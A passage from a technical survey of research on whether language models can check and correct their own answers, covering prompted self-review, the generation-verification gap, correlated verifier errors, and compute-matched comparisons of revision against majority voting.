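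They found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself unaided on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks with answers that are unusually easy to check. A model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question, as in the Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) method. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and simple arithmetic shows whether a solution is right. Reliable external feedback and training on large sets of corrections both helped on a wider range of tasks.

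Their checklist also calls for a strong review prompt in any study that reports that self-correction fails. Kamoi and colleagues noted that most studies of unaided correction had used simple prompts. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* used a more careful one in 2026. It tells the critic not to assume that the answer is right or that it is wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific mistake. The critic may report that it found no errors, but it is not allowed to write a new answer.

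### What newer models do

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on commonsense, mathematics and coding. The main results are averages across nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on about 100 questions from each dataset. Most of the models date from 2024, and some are older. The table compares two methods that answer once with three that revise their answers without outside information. MATH is a set of competition problems, and a dash marks a test that Tie and colleagues did not run.

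| Method | GSM8K | MATH | CommonSenseQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no revision | 86.5% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Step-by-step prompt, no revision | 92.0% | 72.6% | 78.0% | 60.1% |
| RCI | 87.0% | 74.9% | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| CoVe | 92.2% | 79.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% |
| Self-Refine | 91.7% | 81.8% | 81.1% | – |

RCI here uses the same "find problems" instruction as the 2023 experiments, but the changes in score are much smaller. Its average score is within one point of the plain prompt's on GSM8K and MATH, and lower on CommonSenseQA and HumanEval. Individual models varied: on CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 rose from 77.9% to 86.9%, though it had fallen in 2023, while DeepSeek-V3 fell from 83.4% to 73.7%.

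Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction methods bring significant gains, especially on complex tasks, but several of their comparisons start from unequal first prompts. RCI's first prompt, unlike the plain prompt, includes an instruction to think step by step. Compared with step-by-step prompting alone, RCI is five points worse on GSM8K and two points better on MATH. With GPT-4o, the plain prompt scores 91.2% on GSM8K and RCI scores 95.5%, but step-by-step prompting without any revision scores 97.8%. Self-Refine's first prompt contains nine worked examples written as Python programs, so its advantage over the plain prompt does not come from revision alone.

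The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where CoVe and Self-Refine added 19 to 22 points. The average score before revision was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's usual four options, so some of the improvement may come from repairing badly formatted answers. Reflexion may also have had access to the correct labels. In one published transcript, the model receives the message "Answer is CORRECT" after it submits its answer, which the system could produce reliably only with an answer key.

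CorrectBench's more informative measurement counts repaired and broken answers separately. On HotpotQA, CoVe repaired 52% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and broke 6.7% of its correct ones. GPT-3.5 did far worse on CommonSenseQA, even with a neutral prompt. Yet CoVe raised Claude's accuracy only from 88.3% to 88.5%, because most of its first answers were already right.

In *MatSciBench*, reviewing answers lowered accuracy overall but caught some real mistakes, most often in formulas, calculations and concepts. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) describes a growing body of research finding that self-correction remains limited without external feedback.

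The 2023 experiments therefore no longer support a general rule that prompted review makes reasoning worse. The largest losses depended on particular models and prompts, and some newer models can correct many of their errors while making few correct answers wrong. But the evidence for large gains from prompting alone is still weak, because much of the apparent improvement disappears when the first prompt is as good as the review prompt. CorrectBench also has no majority-vote baseline, so even its real gains do not show that revision was the best use of the extra model calls.

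## Is checking an answer easier for a model than producing it?

Early confidence in self-correction came partly from the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. If that is true of language models, a model that writes a wrong answer can still recognise it as wrong. Computer science gives the idea a precise basis, but models benefit from it only on some tasks.

### The argument from computational complexity

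Graph colouring shows the difference between checking an answer and producing one. The solver receives a set of points, some joined by lines, and has to colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. With 10 points and three colours, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible colourings. Checking one means looking at each line once, and a graph of 10 points has at most 24 lines if no two cross. An eleventh point triples the number of colourings but raises the maximum number of lines only to 27.

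Graph colouring belongs to a class of problems called NP. For these problems, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is still unknown whether a computer can always find a solution that quickly, which is the P versus NP question. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check a solution can also find one by proposing candidates and testing each. The difference between checking and solving is the computation needed for the search.

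A similar argument applies to reasoning in words. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares a solution to a path of deductions from the question to the answer. A solver has to find a complete, valid path, while a checker only has to test whether each step of a given path follows.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubted that complexity-theory arguments for checking being easier than solving carry over to language models. Complexity theory describes the work an algorithm has to do, but a model checking a graph colouring may not check every edge. They suggest that models do something closer to approximate retrieval from their training data. If so, a model's accuracy as a checker depends on how familiar the checking task is, even if the task is simple for a program.

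For some tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing it. For example, nothing in a proposed final score for a 2013 basketball game shows whether it is right. Checking the score requires the actual result, and a model that can recall that result could have given it as the answer.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a measure of how much a verifier's judgements are worth. A model samples many answers to each question, a verifier scores them, and each answer gets a weight that depends on its score. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in average accuracy:

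gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Here f is the model that generates answers, g is the verifier, J is average accuracy, û_g is g's score for an answer, and w turns that score into a weight. In self-verification, f and g are the same model. In the simplest version, accepted answers get weight 1 and rejected answers get weight 0, so the gap is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.

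Suppose 60 of 100 answers to a question are right, and the verifier accepts 50 of those and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 70 accepted answers, 71.4% are right, so the gap is 11.4 points. Song and colleagues also used a relative gap, which divides the gap by the largest possible improvement. Here that is 40 points, so the relative gap is 29%.

The gap is positive whenever the verifier accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. That is a low bar. A positive gap shows only that the model can pick out the better answers among those it has already written, and the model may still be unable to correct a wrong one.

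Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On mathematics, the gap was zero or negative for small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B with nearly every verification method. The relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute, at least when the model reasoned before giving a score, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. When one model generated answers and another verified them, a stronger verifier widened the gap, while a stronger generator narrowed it because the generator's mistakes were harder to detect.

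The task mattered as much as model size. The table shows Qwen-2's accuracy before filtering, and the gap in percentage points, on 4×4 sudoku puzzles and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Model size | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Factual accuracy | Factual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.6% | 0.0 | 13.9% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 | 41.5% | 0.3 |

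Checking a finished 4×4 sudoku means looking at 12 groups of four numbers: the rows, columns and boxes. Yet only the largest models became more accurate when their own checks were used to filter their answers. Filtering nearly tripled Qwen-2 72B's accuracy, to 25.8%. Most models did benefit on grade-school arithmetic, where checking seems to save less work. Song and colleagues suggest that the pre-training data probably included examples of people checking arithmetic but not sudokus, which fits the view that familiarity matters more than complexity.

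On factual questions, the gap stayed below one point at every size. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) later found a larger gap for facts that a model has only partly learned. In *The Future of Facts*, they trained eight open models on invented facts. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the fact in answer to a question, and this gap usually disappeared with more training.

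GPT 5.4 showed a similar pattern. For NBA games from around 2013, it gave the right final score about 50% of the time, but when checking scores it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. This comparison makes checking look easier than it is, because random guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on a score.

A fairer comparison is a dispute between two people, one of whom is right. GPT 5.4 picks the right person about 84% of the time if it judges both claims and a coin toss settles any tie. Recalling half of the scores and tossing a coin for the rest would give 75%. Checking therefore has a modest advantage over recall, and more reasoning effort did not meaningfully change the model's ability at checking or recall. The test was also easier than self-verification in one respect, because the wrong scores were altered copies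 of the right ones, whereas Song's models had to judge their own mistakes.

### GPT-4 as the judge of its own puzzles

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four tasks where a program can check any answer exactly: the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, the model must give a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but renames the actions and conditions with unrelated words such as "succumb" and "pain".

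In the self-critique runs, GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a separate call to GPT-4 judged it and wrote a critique. The prompt for each new attempt included all earlier answers and critiques. The loop ended when the judge accepted an answer or after 15 rounds. In other runs, an exact program replaced the judge. In some of these, the program reported only that the answer was wrong, and in others it also described the first error. In a final set of runs, GPT-4 got no feedback and answered the original prompt repeatedly until the program accepted an answer. The table shows accuracy on 100 problems per task.

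| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 as judge | Program: "wrong" only | Program: first error | Program: no feedback, 15 tries | Program: no feedback, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, this was mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers, so the loop discarded them and ended on later, worse ones. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Its critiques described edges that did not exist and often missed the real conflict.

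In that test, GPT-4 judged whether colourings were correct, which a program can check with a single short loop. Its verdicts were right 72% of the time, but rejecting every colouring would have scored 76%, because most were wrong. GPT-4 accepted 4% of the correct colourings and 7% of the wrong ones, so filtering by its verdicts would not have helped.

The two versions of Blocksworld give the best evidence for the objection about retrieval. They differ only in wording, so checking a plan takes the same steps in both, but GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15% of correct plans in the ordinary version and 97% in the disguised one.

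With the exact program as judge, accuracy rose on every task. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the critique made little difference, and that most of the gain came from having many guesses and a reliable judge. Results on three of the tasks support this, since describing the first error changed accuracy by no more than two points compared with saying "wrong". But on Blocksworld, the description raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% that GPT-4 reached with 25 fresh attempts. A specific critique can evidently help when it is correct and the model knows the domain well enough to use it.

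Checking programs written by current models still reject many valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that judge the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Writing such a program is harder than judging a single answer, because the program has to accept valid solutions that its author did not anticipate.

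### Finding a mistake and repairing it

A useful critique has to identify where the mistake is, not only whether the answer is right or wrong. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of simple problem, including sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. Each solution was labelled with its first mistaken step. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the labels for the four tasks they covered.

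The best model, GPT-4, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in 52.9% of cases. More detailed prompts helped models find mistakes but also led them to report more mistakes in solutions that had none.

For the repair test, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where its mistake was, and the model wrote a different version of that step and continued from there. As a control, they repeated this from a randomly chosen location. The last two columns show how many of PaLM 2's wrong answers became right. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) later repeated the mistake-finding test on reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3.

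| Task | GPT-4 finds the mistake | o3 finds the mistake | Repaired, true location | Repaired, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 64.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Shuffled objects | 62.3% | 92.0% | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 82.7% | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0% | 91.0% | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 17.1% | 88.7% | 18.1% | 5.2% |

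PaLM 2 corrected 1.7 to 3.5 times as many answers when it was given the true location of the mistake. Finding mistakes was therefore a major obstacle, but not the only one, since most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the location. The procedure also made up to 11% of the originally correct answers wrong, because some of those solutions contained a mistaken step too. Tyen and colleagues calculated that on the shuffled-objects task, the procedure would raise a model's accuracy to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%.

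Reasoning models have become much better at the search. Part of o3's lead comes from the prompt, since the GPT-4 column shows results from a prompt that gave the whole solution at once. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step in a separate call, it scored 90.7% on shuffled objects, about the same as o3, but it never scored above 44% on matching brackets. The improvement is uneven. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, scored 25% on logical deduction, below GPT-4.

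PaLM 2 had written all of these solutions, so o3 and the other reasoning models were looking for another model's mistakes.

### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model treats a mistake differently when it appears to be its own. Tsui placed the same mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, in one of two positions. It was either part of the user's message or the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If a model corrects the mistake only when it comes from the user, it has the knowledge it needs but fails to apply it to its own text. Tsui measured this as

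blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's) / (accuracy when the mistake is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of reaching the right answer falls when a mistake is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's mistakes but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. In reasoning models it was small and sometimes slightly negative, meaning they recovered from their own mistakes slightly more often than from the user's.

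Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. Tsui traced the problem to the examples that developers use to train models to follow instructions. The typical example in the ordinary collections contained no phrases such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while in two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

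These mistakes were planted, and the model would never have made many of them. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, but the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A loop that reviews a draft in a separate call can present the draft as someone else's work, but this result suggests that this would catch only a small share of the errors.

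### Why a check shares the errors of the answer

A model checks its answer using the same knowledge that produced it. If it has learned a formula wrongly, the wrong formula will look right on review. Such errors can persist across repeated attempts. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave frontier models 1,037 questions from the US law-school admission test, five times each. When a model missed a question, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times, and a majority vote corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers.

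Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much protection a second check loses when errors overlap. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are uncorrelated, only 4% of false claims get past both. This rises to 12% if the correlation is 0.5, and to 20% if it is 1, in which case the second model catches nothing the first missed.

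Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same fixed claims, whereas *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) had 37 open models judge their own and each other's solutions on nine benchmarks. Its measure, verifier gain, is the accept-or-reject version of Song's gap. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier in a different model family. The more a wrong solution resembled the verifier's own solutions, the more likely the verifier was to accept it. As in Song's tests, checking helped more with logic and mathematics than with recalling facts.

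Reasoning training made self-verification less useful. Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers after this training, even as they became better at checking answers from other model families. Song and colleagues found that the relative generation-verification gap grows with pre-training compute, but they tested older base models without reasoning training, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

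The decline has two plausible causes. The first is a bias toward familiar reasoning. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that all six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even though the prompt did not reveal which model had written them. The second is that reasoning models already check their work as they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Those checks missed the errors that remain, so another check by the same model would catch fewer errors.

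Using a verifier from another model family only partly solves the problem. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read 15 models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Neither model had written the claims, so neither could favour its own solutions. This may explain why the benefit was smaller than in Lu's tests.

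Models from different developers share some errors. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 each answered more than 90% of Davidson's questions about stock-market prices correctly, yet they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance. Gorbett's formula implies that replacing a verifier with one from another family can even increase shared errors if the new verifier is less accurate.

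## Does revising beat drawing more answers at the same cost?

Multi-agent debate did worse than a majority vote once both methods used nine answers, and revision needs the same kind of test. Self-Refine with three rounds of critique and revision calls the model seven times, so a fair comparison would give majority voting seven answers too. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared seven reasoning strategies on five models, including GPT-4, and accounted for the compute each strategy used. A majority vote over chains of thought often matched or beat the more complex strategies.

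### What counts as the same cost

The simplest measure is the number of calls to the model, but one call might produce a short verdict and another several pages of reasoning. Many comparisons therefore count output tokens, including critiques and verdicts that the user never sees. That still leaves out the text the model reads, such as all eight solutions when it picks the best of eight. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, calculated that this kind of best-of-N takes 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for a majority vote. Counting only output tokens therefore understates the compute that checking uses. Model developers charge for both input and output tokens, though less for input, so price is another reasonable measure.

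Which method is better can depend on whether we measure tokens or time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a longer chain of thought with a majority vote on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark. The longer chain used tokens more efficiently, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because separate attempts can run at the same time. Revision has the same disadvantage as the longer chain, since each round has to wait for the one before.

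### The best mix depends on difficulty

In an early and influential study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that a chain of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent answers on MATH when a majority vote or a trained verifier chose the final answer from the whole chain. They considered prompting too weak for revision, so they trained Google's PaLM 2-S* on examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a correct one. Because the model had only practised revising wrong answers, it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so they did not simply return the last revision.

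Snell and colleagues then sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty and tried different ways of splitting 128 answers per question into chains of revisions. Accuracy on easy questions was highest with a single chain, while accuracy on harder ones was highest with several shorter chains. They explain that revision improves an attempt that is already roughly right, whereas a fresh attempt can try a different approach. On the hardest questions, extra computation of any kind helped very little.

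Choosing the best split between revisions and new answers for each difficulty level outperformed best-of-N with up to four times fewer answers, for example 64 instead of 256. This count excludes the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty, so the saving shows what would be possible if a system could judge difficulty with almost no extra compute. The saving also depends on a model trained to revise.

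### Prompted revision at equal token cost

Mirzaei ran a stricter test on the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, which had no such training. Mirzaei drew 16 chains of thought for each question, used them to calculate the accuracy and token use of votes of different sizes, and then compared each method with a vote that used the same number of output tokens. The table shows the results for Self-Refine on 150 questions from each benchmark.

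| Model and benchmark | Single greedy answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Self-Refine used about five to six times as many tokens as a single answer but never scored higher. Mirzaei's 36 such comparisons also covered planning, debate, Reflexion and best-of-N. No method was reliably better than a vote among sampled answers, and ten results were reliably worse.

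One experiment isolated the effect of self-judgement by comparing the model's own pick from eight answers with a majority vote over the same eight. On MATH-500, the vote scored 11.3 points higher for the 1.5B model and 17.3 points higher for the 3B model. For the 7B model, it scored only 1.3 points higher, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The smallest model picked the first answer listed about three-quarters of the time.

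With 150 questions, the test could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points or more, so it doesn't rule out smaller gains from revision. It also covers only mathematics and small models from 2024, with one simple set of prompts for each method.

### Revising several answers before a vote

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) combined revision with voting in a method called Self-Enhanced Test-Time Scaling (*SETS*), which they tested on larger models.

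1. The model writes m independent answers.
2. It checks each answer against the conditions in the question and gives a verdict.
3. If it rejects an answer, it writes a new one, with the earlier answers and checks from that chain in the prompt. It then checks again, for up to n rounds.
4. A majority vote over the m final answers decides the result.

With m = 1, SETS is Self-Refine, and without its second and third steps it is an ordinary majority vote. Chen and colleagues compared SETS with both, and with two kinds of best-of-N in which the model either chose one answer from a list or checked every answer and took a vote among those it accepted.

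They reported gains of up to 10.9 percentage points across six datasets: trip planning, meeting planning, logic puzzles from LiveBench, MATH-500, AIME 2024–2025, and a LiveCodeBench task that asks for the expected output of a test. Their main curves show the best settings at each token budget, chosen by accuracy on the test questions. This somewhat favours SETS, which had up to 500 combinations of m and n to choose from, while the vote had at most 100 settings.

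A second experiment avoided this problem by fixing the settings in advance. SETS used 20 answers and up to three rounds, and the ordinary vote used 100 answers. The table shows average accuracy over three runs with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and the average number of output tokens per question.

| Dataset | Self-Refine | Vote over 100 | Vote among accepted answers | SETS | Tokens, vote over 100 | Tokens, SETS |
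|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 59.5% | 49.9% | 60.6% | 68.5% | 35,000 | 48,000 |
| Meeting planning | 54.1% | 48.8% | 55.7% | 59.6% | 56,000 | 63,000 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 48.0% | 52.2% | 58.7% | 60.7% | 46,000 | 30,000 |
| MATH-500 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 88.7% | 89.3% | 47,000 | 25,000 |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 23.3% | 32.2% | 28.3% | 33.3% | 83,000 | 81,000 |
| Test outputs | 74.9% | 54.3% | 64.9% | 77.8% | 17,000 | 21,000 |

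SETS did best on every dataset, but its lead over the vote on AIME was less than one question. Its lead was large on planning and test outputs, where even Self-Refine beat the 100-answer vote with less than an eighth of the tokens. Trip plans are easy to check because the question lists the conditions, such as which cities have direct flights. Voting works less well for them because two plans that differ by one day count as different answers.

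Chen and colleagues also held the token budget fixed and varied the number of rounds, so that more rounds meant fewer initial answers. On the two planning tasks, accuracy rose with more rounds but improved little after about four.

#### Which models gain from checking themselves

The benefit varied widely by model and task. The next table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash over two rounds of revision without a vote. Precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the model rejected. Both were measured on a different sample of answers than accuracy was, so they can't be combined with accuracy to calculate how many errors the model repaired.

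| Dataset | Precision | Recall | First accuracy | Change after round 1 | Change after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 97% | 72% | 77.1% | +10.3 | +13.0 |
| Meeting planning | 74% | 66% | 74.3% | +10.2 | +12.1 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 76% | 62% | 68.0% | +11.3 | +14.7 |
| MATH-500 | 15% | 56% | 94.8% | −3.8 | −1.8 |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 30% | 38% | 73.3% | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| Test outputs | 16% | 46% | 95.3% | +0.9 | +1.1 |

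On MATH-500, the model had few errors left to find, and most of its rejections were false alarms. After one round of revision, it got 19 fewer of the 500 questions right. False alarms don't always lower accuracy, though. They made up almost as large a share of rejections on test outputs, where accuracy rose slightly. Mostly correct rejections don't guarantee a gain either. About 89% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's rejections on AIME were justified, yet it got three fewer of the 60 questions right after the first round.

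Some of the planning gains may have come from better formatting. Chen and colleagues noted that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes gave plans in a format that their program could not read, and a revision could fix that without improving the plan.

The SETS paper also tested whether the method could replace the long reasoning of a "thinking" mode. With a budget of a million output tokens per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using SETS without thinking scored below the thinking mode with a majority vote on all six datasets, including trip planning (64.6% against 80.0%). With a tenth of that budget, SETS without thinking was slightly ahead on the two planning tasks. At the larger budget, SETS with thinking worked best. It raised the meeting planning score from 73.4% to 83.8%, but the MATH-500 score only from 95.6% to 96.4%.

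#### A conflicting result on small models

Bilal and colleagues reported much larger gains for a similar method on small models. Each of their eight parallel chains went through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction before the vote. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on MATH-500 with this method, compared with 29.4% with an ordinary eight-answer vote. Stronger models gained less. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 49.8% to 56.2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 79.0% to 81.6%.

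In this comparison, both methods start with eight initial solutions, but the ordinary vote takes eight model calls while the full procedure takes 104. Judging by the paper's compute figures, refinement used roughly six to 34 times as much computation as the vote, depending on the model. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the two methods with equal computation.

The 1.5B result may also reflect a weak baseline. In Mirzaei's experiment on 150 of the MATH-500 problems, an ordinary vote over eight answers from the instruction-tuned version of the same model also scored 58.0%. Bilal and colleagues' system still scored 55.6% without its critique step, so most of the improvement did not depend on written criticism. Rewriting may mainly have helped the model finish or format its solutions. Chen and colleagues also ran SETS on the instruction-tuned 1.5B model, where it scored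 lower than an ordinary vote on MATH-500.

### Spending more on checking

A model can also leave its answers as they are and spend the extra computation on judging them. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question and check each one up to 50 times. For each check, the model rewrote the answer as a formal proof and looked for errors. If the top answers had similar scores but disagreed, the model compared them in pairs. The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly.

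| Benchmark | Questions | One answer | Vote over 200 | Vote over 1,000 | 200 answers with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Exam II | 15 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 426 | 460 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench maths | 200 | 104 | 118 | 120 | 135 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 73 | 97 |

Checking can favor a correct answer that a majority vote would reject. On one AIME problem, the correct answer, 601, appeared once in 200 attempts, while a wrong answer, 1, appeared 124 times, so a vote would choose 1. The checks gave the single correct solution a score of 98% and the solutions that answered 1 an average of 36%.

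Checking each of 200 answers 50 times, at about 13,000 tokens per check, takes 130 million output tokens, or about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Dropping weak answers after ten checks reduced this to about $200. Using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker reduced it to $12, but this version solved 456 problems on MATH-500, four fewer than the vote, and 119 on LiveBench maths, about the same as the vote. It still beat the vote on AIME, with seven correct answers, and on LiveBench reasoning, with 84.

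The full version used far more compute than a 1,000-answer vote, but a larger vote would probably not have matched its accuracy. On AIME, a vote over 10,000 answers was no more accurate than one over 50. These results are rough because they come from a single run and the AIME set has only 15 questions.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured where checking starts to pay off. If a system writes S solutions and checks each one V times, its cost in units of one solution is

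C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. With eight solutions, 32 checks of each and checks twice as long as solutions, the cost is 8 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 520. The same computation would pay for a vote over 520 solutions.

A second study trained Llama 3.1 8B to check its own solutions and tested it on 128 MATH problems. With 32 checks per solution, the model matched the accuracy of majority voting while generating a quarter as many solutions. But when the checks were included, it used eight times as much computation as voting to reach that accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Checking helped most on hard problems. Both studies therefore suggest voting first and using extensive checks only when more votes no longer help, especially on hard questions.

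### How earlier answers limit later ones

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), independent attempts did better than revisions for the same number of answers, even when the revisions could use error messages from failed tests. The paper tested reasoning models including Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME 2025 and a set of 167 coding problems. A model revising its answers could in principle ignore the earlier ones and do everything that independent attempts can do, but in practice it tends to stay close to them.

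Gu and colleagues considered three explanations for the gap between independent attempts and revisions. One was that independent attempts benefit from a vote or another way of selecting an answer, but applying the same selection to the revisions narrowed the gap without closing it. Another was that longer prompts hurt revisions, but adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code to the prompt did not reduce Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on fresh attempts.

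The evidence best supported the third explanation, that seeing earlier answers reduces exploration. Answers in a chain were more alike than independent ones, and the models reasoned much less before each revision. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth answers gave nearly the same argument and the same wrong result, 147 (the correct answer is 735). Revisions also use fewer tokens because the reasoning is shorter, so a comparison at equal token counts would be less favourable to independent attempts.

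Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, tried to avoid this problem with Iter-VF, a method that shows the model only the question and the previous final answer in each round. The model first checks that answer and then answers the question from scratch. The first round can start with an arbitrary guess, such as "1".

Wu and Yao illustrate the idea with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. A hasty solver subtracts $1 and concludes that the ball costs 10 cents. Suppose the model first checks a guess of $1 for the ball. The bat would then cost $2, and the total would be $3 instead of $1.10. The model has to use both conditions in this check before it starts its own solution, which makes the correct answer, 5 cents, easier to reach.

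Starting with a guess in this way improved accuracy on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of many sizes, using about 20% to 50% more output tokens than ordinary chain of thought. With repeated rounds on MATH-500, Iter-VF beat both majority voting and best-of-N at limited budgets. Ordinary self-correction, which kept the full reasoning from earlier rounds in the prompt, got much worse as that history grew. This fits Mirzaei's results for Self-Refine and suggests that what is kept from earlier rounds matters as much as whether the model revises.

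Wu and Yao also compared methods that call the model twice. For Llama 3.1 8B, they counted two independent attempts as a success if either was right, which is the best any selection method could achieve. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the two attempts scored 84.8%, while Iter-VF's second answer alone scored 90.2%. Iter-VF also won on both levels of API-Bank, a test of calling software tools, but lost narrowly on MBPP, by 61.5% to 62.6%. On the first level of API-Bank, the second independent attempt added only 1.5 points, so the attempts may have been too similar to provide a strong comparison.

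These results cover small budgets. Wu and Yao warn that Iter-VF may stop improving earlier than other methods when computation is plentiful, and suggest running several chains in parallel or voting over all the answers in a chain.

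## Do the self-checks inside a reasoning model's chain of thought correct errors?

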